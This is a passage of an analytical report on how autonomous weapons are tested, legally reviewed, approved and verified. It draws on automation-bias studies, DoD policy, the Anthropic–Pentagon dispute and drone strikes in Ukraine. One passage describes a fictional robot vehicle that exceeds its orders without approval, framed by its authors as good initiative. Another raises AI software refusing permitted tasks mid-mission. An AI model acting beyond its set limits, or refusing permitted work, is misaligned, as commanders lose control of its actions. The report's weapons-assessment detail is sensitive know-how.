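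Kahn and colleagues also give an example of the opposite error. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The seeded-error test with 200 recommendations would miss this kind of mistake, because every recommendation is to attack. If an operator can order an attack that the software advises against, testers also need to include correct warnings and count how often the operator overrides them. Otherwise, a campaign to make operators more sceptical of machines could reduce wrong attacks that the software recommends but increase those it advises against, without testers noticing.

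### Less time, more munitions and tired operators

One result at a quiet desk is weak evidence of how a crew will perform at the end of a night shift. Testers should repeat the seeded-error test in all 12 combinations of time per decision (24, 12 or 4 seconds), number of munitions (one or six) and hour of the shift (first or eighth). The hardest combinations matter most, because Horowitz and Kahn report that earlier research links time pressure to automation bias.

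Twenty errors in each combination would be too few to show clearly that an operator's catch rate had fallen from 60% to 40%, because the two intervals would overlap widely. With 100 errors in each combination, the interval for a 60% catch rate narrows to about 50% to 70%. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the whole test needs 12,000 recommendations. Forty operators could each judge 300 of them in two hours or less, not counting the time needed to tire them. This is cheap compared with live attacks at an assumed $50,000 each. Using many operators also matters, because one unusually careful person could make the crews look more careful than they are.

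The tests should also vary how often the machine is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software could therefore make operators worse at catching the remaining errors. Suppose engineers halve the false targets in the busy box from 5 to 2.5, but the operator, now used to agreeing, catches only 20% of them instead of 60%. Two false targets would get through, the same number as before.

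To measure this, testers would need long sessions in which errors are rare. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong, a test needs about 2,000 recommendations to include 20 errors. Operators who know they are being tested will also check more carefully than usual, so some of the planted errors should appear in ordinary training without warning. In some cases, the screen should show nothing unusual while the munition drifts out of its assigned area.

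Commanders, as well as operators, can weaken a review. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to judge each Lavender target were probably wrong. They attribute Israel's use of the software to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If commanders set such a level too low, even an attentive operator will face far more wrong recommendations, and testing only the operator won't reveal the cause.

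### Feeling in control

The driving study by George and colleagues suggests that operators' own reports of whether they feel in control could mislead, although asking them would be much easier. The researchers put 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36, in a virtual-reality simulator in which the car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and the drivers could only steer. Each driver completed one trial without automation and eight with it. In every automated trial, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

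In four of the automated trials, the driver and the software steered together. The driver felt the software's force through the wheel, and the software sensed the driver's. In the other four, the software steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. After each trial, drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from 1 to 10.

The researchers expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control. Complacency could explain this, but it doesn't fit the comparison between the two modes, in which shared steering produced both faster reactions and, in an exploratory analysis, a stronger feeling of control. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control.

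The surprising result calls for caution. The researchers tested 15 predicted links between behaviour and feelings, and only one held. Drivers felt that the car understood them less when it steered against them. If the tests were independent, about one in five such sets of tests would produce a result at least this strong by chance. The car couldn't actually understand any driver, because its software followed a fixed path and didn't adapt to the person driving.

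Drivers reported a strong sense of responsibility in both modes, apparently because the researchers had told them they had to intervene. George and colleagues connect this to earlier research in which observers blamed drivers of partly automated cars for crashes that the drivers couldn't reasonably have avoided. A munition operator with four seconds to decide could be blamed in the same way, and could accept responsibility without being able to prevent the attack.

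The method transfers well to weapons. Testers can plant silent failures, measure how operators respond, and compare that with how the operators say they felt. The numbers from the driving trials don't transfer, because a driver feels the wheel and sees the road directly, while the munition's operator watches a delayed picture. The drivers were also mostly students and researchers, met a failure in every automated trial, and knew the software was unreliable. Operators' ratings are still useful for improving a console, and an operator who feels in control while missing half the errors needs urgent attention.

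### Adding control up into one score

Officials who have to compare weapons may prefer a single number. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose one for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. They rate a system from 0 to 1 on how well the state that uses it understands it, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene, and can audit it afterwards. The score is a weighted sum:

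score = 0.25 × understand + 0.25 × predict + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

The system passes if it reaches a threshold that rises with *π*, the probability that the most civilian-looking of its possible targets really is civilian:

threshold = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

Here *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which Nayak and colleagues set at 15. With π at 0.85, the threshold is 0.875. They say that the weights are illustrative and that no court has adopted their value of *R*.

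A sum lets strength in one area compensate for weakness in another. The first row of the table is a counterexample from the paper, and the other two rows apply the paper's formula to other invented systems.

| System | Lowest rating (all others are 1) | π | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak override | Override 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.875 | Pass |
| No time to intervene | Time 0 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.875 | Pass |
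| No override at all | Override 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 | Pass |

The second system's abort button works perfectly, but there is no time to press it. No one can stop the third system, yet it passes when the target that looks most civilian has a 50% chance of being civilian.

Nayak and colleagues recognise the problem and require evaluators to check each rating separately as well as the total. This fixes the method but makes the total unnecessary, because any system that meets all five minimums also reaches the overall threshold. An evaluator could report just the five ratings and whether each is high enough.

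Their strongest finding is that all eleven state cyber operations they rated, including the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges, fell short on all five measures, so the result doesn't depend on the weights. The highest total among them was 0.66. The only system to pass was a hypothetical defensive one, which scored 0.91. When three instances of a large language model applied the same rating rules, that system scored between 0.80 and 0.82 and failed. The three instances agreed closely, but copies of one model are likely to make the same misjudgements, and Nayak and colleagues accept that the exercise can't replace a panel of human experts.

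The rating rules themselves could be useful for other weapons. They give an override rating of 0.5 to a system that people can abort only through a channel that may be unavailable. The invented munition would get that rating because jamming can block its abort command. Telling a commander about that weakness directly would help more than reporting a total of 0.85.

### Command instead of control

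Some military researchers think that control is the wrong goal. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) take meaningful human control to mean direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. They argue that this defeats the purpose of autonomy, because the enemy can jam the constant link such oversight needs, and waiting for a human on every decision slows a force down. They add that armed forces already assign responsibility through command.

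Hepworth and colleagues build their alternative on *mission command*, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result they want and the risks they accept, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines that act within tested and certified limits. They think a commander can have justified confidence in what the machine will do, though they don't claim the machine can return the commander's trust.

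A fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital illustrates the idea. The commander tells it to stay concealed and to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. Dust slows it down, adding 2–3%, and it carries on within its orders. Then a fallen tree requires a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through at first, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives.

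Hepworth and colleagues consider this good initiative because the vehicle broke a detailed limit to serve the commander's larger purpose. Most people would probably want a human driver to do the same. But a commander can still turn a vehicle round halfway through a detour, whereas approval after a munition has exploded comes too late to change anything. A munition that may exceed its limits whenever it calculates that the commander would agree has no firm limits. The safer rule for weapons is to let a munition abandon an attack its orders permit but never make one they forbid.

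Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human responsibility always exists, because people decide to deploy the weapon. Supporters of meaningful human control further object that this may identify who sent it, but the tracing condition also requires somebody in the chain to understand the weapon. An officer can be formally in command of a munition whose behaviour they can't predict.

Nobody can supervise a jammed munition, so the command model describes it more accurately than the language of supervision does. But the command model needs its own tests. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly measured how well people understand machines, and have yet to define what it would mean for a machine to understand a commander. Evaluators can work around this by comparing the munition's decisions with the commander's. A commander writes an order and then marks, for 50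 situations, whether an attack would be acceptable. The testers run the munition through the same situations in simulation and on the range, and count separately the attacks it makes against the commander's wishes and those it wrongly declines. They should also give the order to several human officers, because if the officers disagree with one another too, the order is probably unclear.

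## Approving a weapon and keeping the approval valid

Even after a weapon does well in trials, lawyers have to decide whether international law permits its use, and senior officials have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, before it can enter service. Their decisions apply to one version of the weapon in one set of conditions. The weapon or the conditions can change after approval, even while the approved munitions are in storage.

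### The legal weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. Israel and India are not. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews its weapons under its own rules instead. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires a legal review, covering both domestic and international law, whenever an armed service intends to buy or modify one.

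A reviewer has to check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties do for poison gas and blinding lasers. The reviewer also has to check whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, and whether its user can aim it at a specific military target. The invented munition carries an ordinary warhead, so aiming is the difficult question.

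For a rifle, a reviewer can largely answer the legal question from the accuracy of the barrel, because a soldier chooses what to shoot at. The munition's software makes that choice itself, so the reviewer must also consider the software's error rates. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about one attack in ten would be on the wrong vehicle in the quiet box and about half in the busy one, which a lawyer could not learn from design documents alone.

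The law sets no required accuracy percentage, but a state would struggle to argue that it can direct a weapon at military targets if the weapon selects the wrong vehicle as often as the right one. Article 36 covers weapons prohibited in "some" circumstances as well as all, so the reviewer could reasonably find the munition lawful over quiet farmland and unlawful beside a motorway. The written opinion should then make the operating envelope a condition of approval.

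The review should begin during design. A lawyer who learns early that the munition can't receive an abort command when jammed can recommend a smaller search area or a shorter flight. That advice is much harder to follow after the factory has built 5,000 munitions. A favourable review covers only the weapon's expected use, so the commander still has to judge each attack.

### The American senior review

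The Pentagon adds a policy review for most autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding. The table summarises the directive's main requirements.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
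| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and tactics allow for it |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |
| Monitoring | No specific requirement | A system is in place to detect changes in surroundings, data and use |

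A working group of officials from across the department supports the reviewers. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, described the group's job as putting "the paper package together". He also said the directive doesn't cover early research, including field experiments.

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
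- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people in them from sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

The Phalanx gun on a crewed warship fits the exemption for defending ships. The invented munition fits none of the exemptions because it searches for targets. Its manufacturer might try to avoid the review by selling it as semi-autonomous, with the autonomous mode switched off. The directive requires a review for weapons that have both modes, so testers would need to confirm that the manufacturer had removed the autonomous mode and that a crew couldn't restore it with a menu setting.

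The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply under a waiver. But the directive sets no time limit on waivers, so a weapon that entered service because of an emergency could remain there after the emergency ended.

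It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, described the review as "incredibly rigorous". Yet according to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Perhaps the prospect of a review discouraged programme offices from proposing weapons that would need one, or perhaps every weapon they proposed was exempt.

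### What the decision-makers should see

An official may read only one page about the munition. That page should list each claim in the assurance case, whether the trials supported it, and what is still unknown. The results in this example are invented.

| Claim | Result | Verdict | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of its targets are listed radars, in clear weather | No wrong targets in 120 attacks | Met | The wrong-target rate could still be up to 2.5% |
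| The same, in haze with decoys | 4 wrong targets in 60 attacks | Not met | The rate could be as high as 15% |
| It stays within the box and the half hour | The proof is complete, and there were no breaches in 180 attacks | Met | Whether an enemy could shift its position estimate further than the proof allows |
| It ends an attack after at least 99% of planted faults | 499 of 500 | Met | Why it ignored one false position |
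| A civilian comes near a target at most once in 100 missions | Twice in 300 half-hour periods | Not shown | The true rate could be about 2%, and nobody watched at harvest time |
| It finds and attacks at least 60% of radars | 140 of 200 | Met | Whether crews who have faced it before would hide better |

The summary needs "not shown" as a verdict alongside "pass" and "fail". Two visits in 300 periods is below the limit of one in 100, but 300 periods are too few to rule out a true rate above the limit. If the only choices were "pass" and "fail", a programme office would be tempted to call this a pass.

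The officials could use this page to approve the munition for clear weather but not for haze, and to order more surveillance before the harvest. They would still be accepting a wrong-target rate of up to 2.5%, which the page should state as up to about five wrong vehicles in 200 attacks.

One named person should accept that risk in writing, so that the three officials don't each leave it to the others. Military Standard 882E, the American system-safety standard that the directive cites, already calls for more senior officials to accept more serious risks. The person who signs should also be outside the programme, because a programme manager's career may depend on the munition entering service. Commanders who will use the munition need to see the same page, since they must rely on its figures to judge proportionality.

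### What ends an approval

Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so a programme office that wants to avoid a six-month delay will be inclined to call its changes minor.

**New software and training data.** Retraining the recognition network can change its outputs even if the program code stays the same, so a version number has to identify the trained network and its data as well as the code. A related rule in a Pentagon software instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. A human must also approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according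 to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that the same instruction connects operational evaluation to continuous software delivery. This could catch faults sooner, but three senior officials can't personally review a new version every week. The original approval should state which changes the testers may clear themselves, such as better battery management, and which must go back to the officials, such as a new type of target.

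A munition approved for farmland in one country may encounter different lorries, roads and buildings when used in another. Although its software is the same, the trials no longer support the claims about it. The legal opinion may no longer hold either, if the reviewer approved the munition only for places with little traffic.

**Enemy adaptation.** The evidence behind an approval can stop being valid even if the force changes nothing. Suppose the enemy starts fitting tall masts to supply lorries, and the munition's wrong-target rate rises from 2% to 10%. The force could see the change only in its record of attacks. It could therefore end the approval if at least four of the latest 50 attacks with a known result were on wrong targets. If the true rate were still 2%, about 2% of such groups of 50 would meet that threshold. At 10%, about 75% would. Because this rule takes effect only after four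 wrong attacks, the force should also investigate each one immediately.

**Learning after deployment.** Some software can keep learning from new data in the field. Ayeza Areej, writing in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that certification establishes what a system does at one point in time and means less as the system keeps learning. An enemy can also distort what the system sees, for example by repeatedly driving harmless lorries with radar-like antennas past the munitions. If the munitions learned to ignore such vehicles, they might also ignore real radars.

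Areej says the recent drone attacks in Ukraine did not involve weapons learning in the field, so the danger of such learning is still mostly a prediction. But if ten weapons each learn from their own experience, they become ten different weapons, and a trial of one is weaker evidence about the other nine. The simplest solution is to freeze the software before launch. Engineers can still collect data from the field, retrain the network at a base, test the new version and then load it into every munition. This is slower than learning in the field, but everyone knows which version the testers examined.

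### Expiry conditions for the munition

When officials approve a weapon, they should specify what would cause the approval to expire, before anyone has a reason to argue that a particular change doesn't count.

| Event | Consequence | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months pass | The approval ends unless the officials renew it | Date and scope of the approval |
| Engineers change the recognition network or its training data | The new version stays grounded until it passes tests on data its developers have never seen | Version, training data and test results |
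| The force wants to attack a new type of target | New legal and senior reviews | The target library in each munition |
| The crew plans a mission outside the envelope | No launch | Weather, traffic and site list at launch |
| The enemy uses a new kind of decoy or net | No launches in that area until testers have flown the sensor against it | Intelligence reports and images of the decoy |
| The munition hits a protected site or a vehicle carrying civilians | All munitions with that version stop flying until investigators find the cause | Full incident report |
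| Four of the latest 50 attacks with known results hit wrong targets | The approval ends | What each munition declared and what it hit |
| The result is unknown for more than 30% of launches in a month | No more launches until the force can collect better evidence | Every launch, including those with no result |
| The software in a munition differs from the approved version | The launcher refuses to fire it | Automatic check before launch |

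The limit on unknown results prevents a force from keeping its approval by not checking the results of its attacks. If it makes 100 attacks, learns the results of 60, and finds one wrong target, the total number of wrong targets could be anywhere from one to 41.

This evidence is hard to collect because the warhead destroys the munition's memory. The launcher should therefore keep a copy of everything loaded into the munition. If the link works, the munition can send a short message when it commits to an attack, giving its position, the object's classification and its confidence in that classification. Reconnaissance drones can photograph the site later. The force should encrypt any data that stays on board, because an enemy could recover the target library from a munition that aborts and lands intact.

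Incident reports should include near misses. If an operator stops a weapon's dive on a school bus with two seconds to spare, nobody is hurt, but the software has made the same mistake as in a fatal attack. Crews will report such events only if reporting them doesn't automatically put the crew under suspicion.

If these conditions ground every munition after one bad attack, troops could be exposed to enemy radars for weeks. A senior commander might reasonably ask to keep using the munition, and the officials could allow it for a fixed period, such as 14 days, which is much safer than an open-ended waiver. The exception would come with a written reason and tighter limits on where the munition may fly.

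### The counter-drone memo

The Pentagon is trying to speed up approvals. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems, which detect drones or bring them down. According to ExecutiveGov, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

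The memo also requires anyone who rejects an equipment request to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, JIATF-401. If an official hasn't answered a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Published accounts mention no similar explanation for approvals, so a reviewer with doubts may find it easier to approve.

There are good reasons to approve counter-drone systems quickly. Unauthorised drones have flown over American bases, and a jammer can't protect those bases while it awaits approval. Repeating an identical safety review wastes time that testers could spend on a new system. The memo doesn't change the rules on using these systems operationally or authorise violations of law, according to the department's release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer carried as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

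The 10-day count starts only when the lawyers have the necessary information, so the target is less drastic than it sounds. They could send back an incomplete file, but a file can look complete and still lack, for instance, any trial near civilian aircraft. A lawyer has to know enough about testing to spot that in 10 days.

Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, which kept the push for speed. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that it removed references to a deputy general counsel assigned to the Pentagon's drone programmes, including a line under which that lawyer would have helped to coordinate a fielding review. The services now send completed legal reviews to the general counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser. Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain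 the change, which could be an administrative correction or a real reduction in legal support.

The memo doesn't apply to the invented munition, and there would be good reason not to extend it. Many counter-drone systems jam a radio link or fire at a small unmanned aircraft, while the munition uses an explosive warhead on vehicles with people in them, in places where it can mistake a civilian lorry for a target. "The same system and use case" is also a weaker guarantee for the munition because the enemy keeps changing the decoys.

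### Project Agincourt

Hegseth's plans for autonomous weapons go much further than counter-drone equipment. On 30 September 2026 he launched Project Agincourt, which is to create a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Owen West, who took leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the project. It will also test a new way of buying weapons that brings robotics companies and military units together.

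In a letter of 19 October, quoted by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. They promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and said that commanders must be able to use them in combat. They also want commanders in the Pacific and Europe to choose different combinations of systems.

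A weapon can meet its paper requirements by doing well in an outdated test. If approval takes 18 months and the enemy changes its jammers every three months, the weapon will enter service tested against jammers that are six generations old. Faster development also helps when a weapon proves unsafe, because engineers can get a fix to troops sooner.

Companies in a competition build what the scoring rewards. Suppose two companies enter the same munition with different confidence settings. The cautious version attacks 60 of 100 radars and one civilian lorry. The aggressive version attacks 80 radars and 20 lorries. If the judges count only radars, the aggressive version wins and the Pentagon buys thousands. The judges need to count wrong targets too, and disqualify any entry that attacks more than a set number of them.

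A force that selects weapons by their combat performance has to approve them before using them in combat. Under the directive, a weapon is fielded once a force makes it available for operational use, even if it is still a prototype. Use in experiments and exercises doesn't count as fielding. So unless an autonomous prototype is exempt, it needs the senior approvals or a waiver before a unit sends it against real targets.

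Some lawmakers were worried about the pace before Project Agincourt began. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he didn't want the department to move so fast that it set policy without thinking through the consequences. He also feared that taking humans out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. He was criticising the planned revision of the directive, but his concerns apply at least as strongly to a programme that uses combat to choose weapons.

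The president can create the new command under existing law, but its planned budget and buying powers may require legislation, according to the National Law Review. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 31 December as the deadline for discussing those powers with Congress and 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander. Vincent reports that, under the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

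### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would put much of the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association. It would require appropriate human judgement, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also forbid the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests.

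The main advantage of a law is that the Pentagon couldn't rewrite it alone. A clear law would also give lawmakers something firm to compare with public statements about the policy, which are not always reliable. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the current directive "maintains" that a human operator has always been in the loop, but the 2023 text contains no such requirement.

The objection is that technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be outdated within six months. Horowitz, however, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law the central role of humans in decisions about force. The incident repository also seems unlikely to become outdated, because investigators will need to know what went wrong whatever software a weapon uses.

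As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate has not passed the committee's version, and a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise in mid-November. *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026), a local newspaper column, said negotiations were still under way on 28 November. Soon afterwards, a headline in Defense Daily's *Navy Nominations Clear Committee, Top Two Excluded From En Bloc Vote* described support in the bill for Autonomous Warfare Command as "tenuous".

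If Congress doesn't pass a final version before 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The autonomy provisions could still return. The committee based them on a bill co-written by Senator Jack Reed, who is in line to become its chair after Democrats won both chambers in November.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier may also believe that its product isn't fit for a weapon. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful use". When Anthropic refused, Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that he would remove the company from the military supply chain, and he made the decision formal on 3 March.

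Anthropic's stated reason for refusing autonomous weapons was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, he said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Its published terms also rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, though Transformer considers that limit rather weak.

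In its formal decision, the Pentagon called the continued use of Claude a "significant supply chain risk" and its removal "necessary to protect national security". A defence official told NOTUS, in a statement about military AI generally, that responsibility for lawful use belongs to the operator and the chain of command. On this view, a company shouldn't decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. A commander would also have good reason to worry about software that might refuse a task mid-mission.

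Two courts have ruled differently under different laws. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation of Anthropic because the law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", whereas Anthropic had openly enforced a contract's terms. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld another designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that building restrictions into Claude could count as manipulating the product, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions".

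Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if they can be blacklisted for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely. No later ruling has been found.

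The September ruling concerned the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier and did not settle whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. The word "lawful" doesn't settle that either, because a use can be lawful in principle even when the software is too poor to carry it out. For example, the invented munition could have a lawful target in fog that its sensor can't penetrate.

A supplier's warning is important evidence because the supplier has usually tested the software more than anyone else, but it isn't conclusive. The supplier may be too cautious, want to protect its reputation, or know little about the particular weapon. The approval file should contain the warning and the test results behind it. If officials still want to use the software, they should run their own trials, including tests of whether it refuses permitted tasks. Whoever accepts the remaining risk should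 then explain in writing why the supplier is wrong.

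## What other states and inspectors can check

The people who test and approve a weapon can take it apart, fly it and read its logs, but another state or a UN investigator usually has only wreckage, radio recordings and statements from people with a stake in the findings.

Suppose the invented munition could run either of two versions of its software. The first waits for the operator's approval before the munition dives, while the second treats ten seconds of silence as approval. The difference might be a single line of code. The airframe, camera and radio are the same, and the munition circles and dives the same way with either version, so a film of the attack wouldn't show which one it was running. The owner could also load the first version for a morning inspection and the second for an afternoon mission.

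The electronics are ambiguous too, because a camera and processor that can follow a chosen vehicle may, with different software, also be able to choose one. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises CSIS findings on small modules that guide a drone through the last part of its flight, after a person has chosen the target. These modules raise hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, and one company sells such a module for $50 to $100. A Ukrainian target-recognition system the size of a bar of soap fits several kinds of drone.

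### The ten drones near Chasiv Yar

*Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) summarises a claim that New Scientist published on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, made the claim at a press event organised by a Ukrainian embassy. He was describing a test from two years earlier. Some later commentary, including the article in Homeland Security News Wire, leaves out when the test took place.

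*Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, from the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, gives the fullest account. Ten quadcopters flew for about ten minutes, covering three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then searched a set area on their own, with the task of destroying whatever their recognition software found there. The operators received no video and couldn't intervene. The team later sent piloted drones to inspect the result and concluded that the quadcopters had killed several soldiers and destroyed a lorry. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two deaths.

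Kokhanovskyy was in a position to know, but his account is almost the only evidence. Nobody has a video of the attack, and bodies in a heavily contested area don't show what killed them unless someone filmed the same ground shortly beforehand. He also has a commercial interest, since he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. The government has not confirmed the test and probably won't, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

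Even if every detail is true, the account doesn't establish how the drones chose their targets or how they would have responded to a civilian. If they attacked everything they recognised, the choice of area was the only protection for a farmer or a surrendering soldier.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

Investigators had much more evidence after the Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026, in which a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The table lists the main findings, what each one supports and what it leaves open.

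| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator | Nobody steered the drone by radio | Whether it trailed an optical fibre, which can carry commands without an antenna |
| No radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was watching live video by radio | Whether the drones could receive commands, since a receiver can stay silent |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone could process images on board | Whether the computer chose targets or only kept the drone on course |
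| Stored terrain images, and code for recognising certain objects | The software could navigate by camera and had learned to recognise targets | Whether the recognition software chose the target in this attack |

Together these findings make autonomous targeting the most likely explanation, although none would be enough alone. A drone with no antenna might be flying to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades, so the claim that it chose its own target depends mainly on the code.

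The point of impact doesn't help. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the propane tanks it was apparently heading for.

Some of the evidence comes from two similar drones, whose wreckage Ukrainian officials showed to reporters. The newspaper's article didn't show the remains of the drone that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, and said that it doesn't sell them in Russia and can't trace them through resellers. The interpretation of the code, however, comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war. A neutral laboratory could check that interpretation if Ukraine supplied a full copy of the computer's memory and a record of who had handled the computer since the crash.

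The experts could read the memory because nobody had encrypted it. Evidence this good may become rare, because a force that encrypts its data in case a weapon is captured also keeps investigators from learning what the weapon was searching for.

### Four possible checks

Outsiders would learn more if states agreed in advance to provide evidence. The table compares four ways of doing this.

| Check | What it could prove | How a state could get round it | What it would give away |
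|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed record of each attack | A particular approval was on record soon after the attack | Leave attacks out, or stage the approvals | Sensor pictures and tactics |
| Inspection of weapons and control links | The inspected weapon can't attack without an operator's signal | Change the software or a circuit board afterwards | Radio design and resistance to jamming |
| Shared test procedures | The tested version met a common standard | Put a different version into service | Weaknesses that an enemy could exploit |
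| Published review methods | The state has a procedure that asks the right questions | Publish the procedure and ignore it | Very little |

**Attack records.** In a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep tamper-evident records of attacks, which they could disclose later. For a weapon that needs an operator's approval, a simple version could work like this:

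1. The operator's console saves the picture the operator saw, the time of the alert, the time of the approval and the munition's serial number.
2. A computer calculates a *hash* of the record, which is a short code that depends on every part of it. Changing one pixel gives a different hash, and with a modern method nobody knows a practical way to make a second record with the same one.
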